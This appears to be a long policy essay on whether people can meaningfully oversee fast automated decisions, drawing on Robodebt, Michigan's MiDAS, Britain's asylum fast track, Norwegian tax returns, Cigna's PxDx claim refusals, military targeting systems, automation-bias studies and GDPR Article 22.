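Once a machine can read the whole file, the remaining arguments for processing time are arguments for a human decider. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible grounds for such a right: that people are more accurate overall, that individuals have an interest in taking part and getting reasons, that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or ignore individual circumstances, and that machine decisions harm people outside the case. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right, partly because human decisions often have the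 same faults.

Huq would replace it with a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In the narrow statistical sense, a system is calibrated when its confidence matches its record, so that about 90% of the claims it scores as 90% likely to qualify do qualify. Huq intends the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination too. That breadth matters for the woman whose letter is missing, because a system could be statistically calibrated across a million claims without ever asking her for it. If due process includes asking her, Huq's right would again require a response window.

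His argument is strongest against the assumption that a hurried official gives people something a machine cannot. It is weaker against the view that only a person can owe another person an explanation, because that view does not depend on how well the official or the machine performs.

### What an instant ruling would have to show

Together, these arguments suggest that an instant ruling can be called deliberated only if it answers the arguments made, a good argument could have changed it, and someone is answerable for it.

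Suppose the woman writes that she cannot sit for more than 20 minutes and that her doctor confirms it. If the agency refuses her and says only that she does not meet the criteria, it has not answered her. It would answer her by explaining why she could still do a job that lets her stand, even if the explanation is wrong. Many legal systems already require officials to give reasons. But if the agency refuses her before she can write anything, it has no argument to answer, so an agency cannot meet this condition without a response window.

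Written reasons cannot show whether a good argument could have changed the ruling. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, and the researchers detected its effect only by comparing different versions of the case. Posner has the same worry about AI. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said it was unclear whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its decision.

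However, a machine is easier to test than a judge. An agency could add the doctor's letter to the woman's file and run the system again, then run it with only her name or her phrasing changed. The ruling should change in the first test and stay the same in the others. At 4 seconds a run, 100 variations would take less than seven minutes, whereas no judge could decide the same case 100 times with a fresh mind. GPT-5 passed a similar test in the accident case, since its answer changed with the relevant law and facts but not with which party was more sympathetic. The agency would also have to run the unchanged file repeatedly to check that the ruling stays the same. Posner and Saran cite research in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question in up to half of cases. With such a model, a different ruling after the letter was added would be weak evidence that the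 letter caused the change.

A person is answerable for a ruling if they can be identified, have to defend it, can reverse it and face consequences for a pattern of bad ones. They don't necessarily have to read each ruling before it goes out. But if the system were wrong 5% of the time, an official who answers for 7,200 rulings a day would be responsible for 360 mistakes a day and would need some way to find them.

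### What each side would still dispute

Supporters of AI judges could accept these conditions and object that courts do not meet them. According to the debating speech, nobody can verify whether a human judge has read all the papers, and judges often construct their reasons after reaching a decision. It is fair to ask why a machine should have to prove that it is open to argument when a judge need only claim to be. One answer is that a fault in one system affects every case it handles, whereas judges do not all share the same faults. Supporters also argue that extra safeguards would burden people waiting for a decision. According to Neilson's *'Work with the grain'* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, has urged Australian judges to embrace AI for the sake of access to justice and public confidence.

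In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) objects that the speech ignores why being judged by a machine does not feel right. He thinks people sense countless details of a situation that they cannot name. If so, an AI ruling could meet every condition and answer every stated argument and still miss what matters most. But the same sensitivity may have led judges to favor the repentant defendant, and without some outside check nobody can tell whether it reflects insight or bias.

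Other critics object to the decider's nature, and their objections would be just as strong if the machine took a month to decide. Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, has suggested that AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman". Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, accepts AI for summarizing large volumes of material but says it should never displace the human role of judging.

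Eric Alston and William Lehr raise a problem for the test of whether a good argument could have changed the ruling. Their abstract, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identifies three kinds of case that go beyond the information available at the time: situations the law did not anticipate, standards too imprecise to settle the matter even when the facts are clear, and values with no common measure. People disagree in such cases about which arguments are good, so an agency has no agreed answer against which to test its system. The test therefore works much less well for a dispute about what society can reasonably expect of someone in pain than for a missing letter.

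Posner prefers human judges in close cases because they are answerable. If a case could go either way, he said in his lecture, a person should flip the coin so that others can dispute the result. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, doubts that putting a person in charge will be enough. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers a machine whose advice is better than the official's own judgment. Deferring to it is often rational each time, but if institutions ask for a justification only from officials who depart from the advice, officials may gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. They would still be formally answerable for rulings they could no longer assess. A supporter of AI could reply that officials need only know how often the system is wrong, but they could not use an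 error rate to explain to a woman why the system refused her claim.

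## What happened when officials decided large numbers of cases at speed?

Governments have already made decisions about people in bulk, and courts, auditors and commissions have examined the results in detail. Australia and the US state of Michigan used computers to accuse people of taking benefits they were not owed. Britain kept human judges but gave some asylum seekers about a week to prepare an appeal. All three schemes ended up in court. Norway assesses most wage earners' income tax automatically, with far less trouble, which suggests that speed alone does not make bulk decisions unfair.

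### Robodebt

In 2004, Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, began comparing the earnings that claimants declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. An officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require employers to detail what they had paid.

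From 2015 a scheme that became known as Robodebt replaced most of that work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system spread a person's annual pay, taken from tax records, evenly over the fortnights and compared each share with what the person had declared for that fortnight. If the share was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their pay. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

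But the law tied benefits to what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. His $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that he had $500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work. Averaging sometimes worked in people's favor, as Glenn noted, but it could not show what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

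The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the recipients. According to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, people had 21 days to answer the first letter, which the agency raised to 28 after the Ombudsman found the shorter period unfair in some circumstances. According to the 2023 Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business. The agency deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the agency could have expected most debts to be based on averages alone.

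People who did respond could still be given a debt that was too high. Glenn describes a casual worker, Ms D, who had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The system calculated that she owed $2,203.24. She asked for a reassessment and, by her account, got a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that the agency had reviewed the debt and upheld it. Eleven days after her request, a specialist worked through her payslips and cut the debt to $332.21.

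The full version began in September 2016 and sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases the old process had investigated in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averages, or 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

Several checks could have stopped the scheme. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared that proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but it cleared four other people. Glenn concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. He also noted in that report that the agency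 had never modeled how many debts were too high or too low. Tribunal members set aside some debts because an average could not prove them, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the agency corrected the individual cases but kept using the method. The agency stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that they could not establish a debt.

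Compensating people took longer still. In 2020 the government announced refunds, which came to $746 million for about 381,000 people, and it canceled debts totaling $1.751 billion. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, of which about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million (The New Daily, *Robodebt settlement approved*, 2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who chose an individual assessment should start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in late 2016 could therefore wait more than eleven years for full compensation.

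### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 ruling in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, claimants had ten days to reply, and if they did not, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after their benefits ended.

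Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, and 44% of those in the 22,589 cases it had referred to an investigator. That is about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. The share depends heavily on which cases are counted. The often repeated figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state reversed about 47.5% of another batch, reviewed in early 2017, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

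In most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The system had therefore often been right that money was owed but wrong about fraud, which carries a penalty and can lead to prosecution. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. This is much the same mistake as Robodebt's, though the two systems made it independently.

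The findings took effect long before anyone checked them. The state took people's wages and tax refunds, and prosecutors charged some of them with crimes. WKAR (2017) reports that the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped charges against 186 people. In 2016, the state's auditor found that the agency had not told people clearly enough why it accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency had said employees would start double-checking the system's findings in fall 2015, two years after the system began making them.

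In the Cahoo case, the appeals court refused to dismiss a claim that agency staff had violated the right to due process, which includes notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes a person's property. Claimants brought the main state court case, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, in 2015. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violations of the state constitution, and a few months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

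### The Detained Fast Track

Officials running Britain's Detained Fast Track decided asylum claims hastily without any automation. The Home Office, the interior ministry, locked up some asylum seekers while it considered their claims, and decided them within a few days, sometimes within 24 hours, according to New Law Journal's *Landmark case on "unlawful" asylum fast-track* (2014). By 2013 almost one in five asylum seekers went through the fast track, according to Detention Action, the charity that challenged it in court. The Home Office refused 99% of these claims and 72% of others, according to Bindmans' *Unfair and unlawful* (2015). This gap doesn't prove that haste caused refusals, because the Home Office was supposed to pick straightforward cases for the fast track, and those may have included more weak claims.

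People refused under the system could appeal to an independent tribunal, and the court case that ended the system was about those appeals. An appellant had two working days to lodge an appeal, and the Home Office then had two working days to produce its evidence. The ordinary rules allowed 14 and 28 days. The hearing followed within three more working days, and the judge had to rule within two working days of the hearing. Nicol (2015) calculated in the High Court judgment, *Detention Action v First-tier Tribunal*, that a hearing would normally take place within seven working days of the refusal.

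In those seven days a lawyer had to take instructions from a client in detention, prepare a statement, have documents translated, find an expert witness and the money to pay for one, and often apply for bail. The Home Office refused many applicants because it did not believe them, so their appeals depended on finding evidence to support their stories, perhaps from the countries they had fled. A solicitor with long experience of these cases said that guards brought clients to court only about 45 minutes before the hearing, and that lawyers who first met their clients there had to talk to them through glass in a room shared with others.

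The government relied on a safeguard that required judges to move a case to the ordinary timetable if they were satisfied that it could not be decided justly in the time allowed. In *Lord Chancellor v Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal explained why this was not enough. In practice, an appellant's first chance to ask for the move was at the hearing itself. To succeed, he had to point out all the gaps in his own evidence, and if the judge refused, he then had to win the appeal despite the gaps he had just exposed. Judges would also be reluctant to postpone a hearing once everyone had arrived.

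The court accepted that the tribunal's judges were independent specialists who would usually reach the right answer on the material in front of them, but appellants did not have time to assemble that material. The court held the rules structurally unfair and therefore unlawful, but left it to the rule-makers to decide how much longer appellants should get. Ministers had suspended the system on 2 July 2015, four weeks before the ruling, according to Detention Action's *Further defeat for government over Fast Track asylum process* (2015).

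Asylum appellants on the fast track seem to have struggled to prepare their cases without a lawyer. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Fast Track Asylum Disposals and Outcomes*, unrepresented appellants at Harmondsworth, a detention center for men, won 4 of 411 appeals (1%) between April 2013 and March 2014, while those with a lawyer won 111 of 659 (17%). Lawyers probably account for only part of the gap, because stronger cases were more likely to qualify for publicly funded representation.

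Judges heard about 10,000 appeals under an earlier version of these rules, in force from 2005 to 2014, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Today the Supreme Court has dismissed an appeal* (2021). The UK Supreme Court held in *R (TN (Vietnam)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021) that each of those rulings stood unless the person could show that their own case had been unfair. The woman who brought the challenge had received her refusal on 14 August 2014 and lost her appeal eight days later. Her challenge lasted another seven years, and the court found that her appeal had been fair.

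### Routine decisions in Norway and a German limit

Norway's tax administration sends most wage earners a tax return already filled in with information from employers, banks and others. The return arrives in March, and people have until the end of April to correct it. Anyone who does nothing is treated as having accepted it, and a computer calculates the tax. Taxpayers who notice a mistake later can amend the return themselves for three years.

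Like Robodebt, the Norwegian service treats silence as agreement and relies on employers' reports. But a year's pay is the right figure for an annual tax, while it doesn't show how much someone earned in a particular fortnight, which is what Robodebt used it to estimate. The Norwegian return also arrives at the same time every spring and covers the year that has just ended, so people expect it and still have their records.

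Public acceptance of the service is weaker evidence of its fairness than it looks, because many taxpayers get a refund. Elsewhere in the region, Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticized the tax administration in 2019 for assessing people automatically without a proper basis in law. Finland then passed general rules, in force since May 2023, that allow an authority to automate only matters that need no case-by-case judgment. Under these rules, anyone who does not get what they asked for must have a free way to request reconsideration.

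Germany had set a similar limit in 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. So a computer may issue a decision that follows directly from the facts, but may not choose between several lawful outcomes. Section 24 requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. Tax and social security law have their own provisions on automation, and the social security provision allows it unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

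Section 35a's limit on discretion would not have prevented Robodebt's main fault. Calculating a benefit from fortnightly income involves no discretion, and the Australian system went wrong because it lacked the fortnightly figures. The requirement that a law permit the automation would have helped more, since officials would have had to put the averaging before parliament. The companion rule would have obliged the agency to consider Ms D's payslips, but it would not have helped a person who never received the letter. It is less clear whether the limit on discretion would have covered Michigan's fraud findings. Deciding whether a claimant meant to cheat takes judgment in the ordinary sense, but German courts can fully review a finding of intent, so it arguably falls outside what section 35a means by discretion.

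### The five times compared

The government opened the Australian and Michigan cases, so nobody was waiting for an answer. The table gives the delay before the accusation where known.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Detained Fast Track appeals | Norwegian tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time | Automatic once the reply period ended | Automatic in computer-only cases | Ruling due within 2 working days of the hearing | Automatic in routine cases |
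| Waiting time | No claim pending; letters came up to five years or more after the earnings | No claim pending | About 7 working days from lodging the appeal | Weeks to months after the April deadline |
| Response window | 21 days, later 28 | 10 days | About 7 working days from refusal to hearing | About six weeks, then three years to amend |
| Review time | None in most online cases | None in 64% of the unappealed findings | Not applicable, since judges decided | None in routine cases |
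| Correction time | Weeks for some who contested; over three years for many refunds | Up to almost four years | No general correction; seven years in the test case | Usually short, since taxpayers can amend online |

Both the best and the worst of these systems processed cases automatically. The Norwegian service differs from the others in its response window and in how easily people can correct a mistake. It also differs in what is at stake and whom it affects, since someone on unemployment benefits is less able to absorb a mistake than the average taxpayer. Four cases from four legal systems cannot show which of these differences explains the outcomes.

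### What speed added

Robodebt would still have sent a false debt to the man who worked for half the year if its computer had taken an hour to calculate each average. From July 2015, before the online system opened, staff applied the same approach more slowly, by hand, to about 100,000 discrepancies, according to Glenn. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those debts were wrong, but an average was no better as proof when an officer calculated it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which was for slower processing. They included a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, access to the rules for independent experts, and ample opportunity to challenge a debt before collection.

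Speed did increase the number of people a bad rule reached. The number of wrong decisions is the number made each week, times the share that are wrong, times the weeks until someone stops them. Suppose a quarter of decisions are wrong and the agency takes 13 weeks to notice and stop. At the old Australian pace of 20,000 a year, it would have made about 5,000 decisions, 1,250 of them wrong. At 20,000 a week, it would have made 260,000, with 65,000 wrong.

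The number of weeks the scheme ran matters just as much, and processing speed does not determine it. By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people in total. If we subtract the 99,404 people with averaged debts in the online system by late January 2017, and allow for up to 100,000 more from the manual phase, over 230,000 people remain. The scheme reached them after its faults were public knowledge, because the government refused to stop it.

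Speed also changed which cases officials pursued. When each investigation took an officer's time, the Australian agency pursued only the 20,000 discrepancies most likely to be real overpayments. Once processing took little staff time, the agency no longer had to be selective, and it planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. People with small or innocent discrepancies, whom the old process would have left alone, now had to defend themselves.

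Fast decisions also used up the agency's capacity to correct them. The agency sent 20,000 letters a week. If one in ten recipients disputed the result and each dispute took an officer an hour, disputes alone would occupy about 57 officers working 35 hours a week. The agency had planned for as little human contact as possible. Callers faced long waits, and it eventually had to hire many temporary staff. Quick first decisions therefore made corrections slower for everyone who needed them, much as Susser's idea of displacement predicts.

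The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, gave automation more of the blame. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that she called the decision to remove human involvement a key factor in what went wrong. The Michigan figures offer some support, since the review reversed 85% of the computer's own findings but only 44% of those an investigator had also handled. The computer did not refer cases at random, so the gap may partly reflect easier or clearer cases. Even if investigators accounted for the whole gap, they still got almost half of their cases wrong. An investigator can also ask the claimant what happened, and extra processing time is no substitute for that. It is a separate question whether an official who has only seconds per case adds anything.

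The British appeals are the strongest evidence against attributing these failures to automation. Trained judges heard each case in person, but the system was still unlawful because appellants had only seven working days to gather evidence that could take months to obtain. Giving the judges another month to deliberate after the hearing would not have helped these appellants or the woman with the missing doctor's letter.

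The cases mostly support the rival account. The decisive faults were a rule that could not prove what it was meant to prove, notices that did not arrive or lacked an explanation, too little time to respond, and years of delay in correcting errors. Speed made each fault worse by increasing the number of people affected and overwhelming the staff who might have helped them. An agency can limit that effect by expanding only as fast as it can check and correct its decisions. The Australian agency began with a limited release of 1,000 cases in July 2016, but within months it was sending 20,000 letters a week without having properly evaluated its pilots.

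### A repeat in 2025

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, made several of the same mistakes in 2025. It stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after comparing their claims with Home Office travel records that seemed to show they had left the country for good. Many had only gone on holiday, and the records had missed their return. Like averaged pay, the records were enough to justify checking a claim but not to decide it. The authority suspended payments before asking families to prove that they still lived in Britain.

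The correction came much sooner than in Australia. Within weeks of the first press reports, the authority apologized and said that it would give families a month to reply before it suspended any payment. The month helps only if the letter arrives and the family can find the proof.

Australia's safeguards remain incomplete. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, has promised to leave AI-assisted decisions to a person. That promise alone would not have covered Robodebt, which used no AI, only tax records and division.

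## Can people oversee decisions that arrive faster than they can read them?

An agency can calculate in advance the work needed to oversee a fast system by multiplying the number of cases by the review time for each. At 15 minutes each, checking the 7,200 claims that the benefits system decides in a day would take 1,800 hours, a day's work for 225 officers. An agency with fewer officers has to let the queue grow back, leave some rulings unchecked or spend less time on each, as the American health insurer Cigna did.

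### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna pays for the test or treatment. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is enough time to read five words at 250 words a minute.

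One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 refusals. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of 78 doctors working full time for eight weeks.

Cigna disputes ProPublica's portrayal of PxDx more than its count of refusals. The count comes from a company spreadsheet of PxDx cases per doctor, which former Cigna doctors said were all refusals, and Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about it. Cigna (2023) replied that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, happens after treatment, and costs most patients nothing extra. It also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims.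 These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the system handled about 5 million claims in two months and automatically paid 4.7 million of them.

Cigna's description of the doctors' role is harder to reconcile with the records. The company says a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, in groups of no more than 50, according to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. At the average pace, a doctor would spend one minute on a group of 50.

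Quick review also led Cigna to refuse claims that it would otherwise have paid. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead it to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the refusals saved money only if nobody opened the file.

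Nick van Terheyden, a physician, took a $350 vitamin D test for bone pain. It confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

A doctor who takes longer can catch errors that a quick one would miss. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. She said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and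 warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't work faster.

### A doctor who only pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 federal judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the PxDx algorithm. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd held that when a health plan promises a decision by a medical director, an algorithm cannot make that decision even if "a medical director pushes the button". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) adds that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

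The word "allegedly" matters because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true. Drozd also found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had not gone through PxDx, and he dismissed everyone's claims for the unpaid benefits, though he let them try again. Cigna (2025) then denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, proposed that they argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica counted.

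State legislatures have moved faster. California's ban on refusing coverage based solely on AI took effect in January 2025 (Macasero, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025). Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed similar laws in 2025 (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026), and seven more states followed in 2026 (Becker's, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026). RISE, a trade body, counts more than a dozen states with such rules (*AI health insurance laws*, 2026).

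An insurer can easily comply with a ban on decisions made "solely" by AI without reviewing anything. Every PxDx refusal went out under a doctor's electronic signature, and California already reserved refusals on medical grounds for licensed professionals. A law that covers only AI might also miss PxDx, because it matches codes against a list. Georgia's law avoids that gap by also covering "other software tools."

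Arizona's law is stricter. It requires the medical director to "individually review" each refusal on medical grounds and exercise independent judgment. That seems to rule out signing 50 refusals at once, but the law sets no minimum review time. Utah's 2026 law sets time limits for decisions, which protects patients from delay but adds to the pressure on reviewers.

A legal minimum review time might not help much, since a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. Regulators could instead use records that insurers already keep. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and an official with those scorecards and the doctors' working hours could repeat ProPublica's calculation. Maryland now requires insurers to report their refusals every quarter and lets its insurance commissioner investigate significant increases. Those reports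 would show a surge in refusals but not a drop in the time doctors spend on each one.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. Officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

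If the officers were right, up to 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the women among them, but not a man the system had wrongly identified as a militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot easily check their account.

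Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person less than six hours at 20 seconds each, or 500 hours at half an hour each, which 63 analysts could cover in eight-hour shifts. A large military could manage that, and planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the number of strikes alone does not show that the reviews were hasty.

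One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

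A human who makes the final decision may still lack enough time or current information. If the intelligence was out of date, an analyst could have studied it for an hour without learning that the building was a school. Cigna could eventually pay van Terheyden his $350, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike, so all the checking has to happen beforehand.

### When reviewers have enough time

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a machine's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking. Psychologists documented this bias among pilots and in health care, and attributed it partly to a belief that machines are more likely to be right and partly to reluctance to do the mental work.

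Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, in government decisions. In three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, including the civil servants in the third experiment.

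In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims.

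These experiments showed that people did not defer to algorithms more than to experts, but not that they deferred to either by the right amount. They also did not test reviewers who had hundreds of cases to clear by the end of the day.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. They found that the software had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because American judges overrode it so often. There is little evidence on whether the overrides made decisions better or worse.

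Frequent overrides can show that a reviewer is independent, but they can also increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a system decides 100 claims and gets five wrong. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 2.5 wrong rulings on average. If she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 95 correct rulings, she adds 2.85, so more wrong rulings go out than if nobody had checked. A reviewer has to be more careful to improve on a more accurate system.

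In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova had 292 people choose between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from another, equally accurate participant. People chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust its predictions. But they were less likely to intervene when the predictions were least accurate, so letting them make adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

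People affected by a decision may still value human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday homes, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city looked for illegal rentals. In some versions an AI system decided alone, and in others it decided together with a person. Participants rated the joint arrangement higher on ability and benevolence. They also saw the process as fairer, seemingly because they rated the arrangement higher on ability and possibly on integrity. It made no clear difference whether the system followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities.

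Earlier studies mostly found that adding a person made no difference. Yurrita and colleagues note that in two of them the person only supervised the system, checking either every decision or just the ones where the system was unsure. People may give less credit to a supervisor than to someone who helps make the decision, which would fit the high fairness ratings that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for officials who always did their own analysis.

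But Cigna's refusal letters, like these scenarios, described human involvement. A signature can raise perceived legitimacy even when the person who signed did nothing else. Van Terheyden, who had medical training, became suspicious because his letter was vaguely worded. If an agency tells claimants that an officer reviewed their case, it should be able to say how long the officer spent and how often officers change the result.

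### What European law requires

European law tries to distinguish real human involvement from merely signing off on an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

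The word "solely" could have created the same loophole as in the American state laws. EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer for the decision under Article 22, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

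By that reasoning, PxDx's flags would probably count as decisions if it operated in Europe, because the doctors almost always followed them. The ruling is harder to apply to a reviewer who reads each file carefully and agrees with an accurate system 95% of the time. She draws strongly on the system in one sense, but she would notice a mistake. No one could tell her apart from a colleague who approves everything unread by looking only at how often they agree with the system.

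A regulator could plant mistakes to tell whether officers are reviewing files or just signing them. Software sometimes inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray screens that airport security staff watch, to test their attention. A benefits agency could mix files with known errors into each officer's work and count how many the officer catches. If officers caught none of 20 planted mistakes, their signatures would be weak evidence of review, whatever the time records showed.

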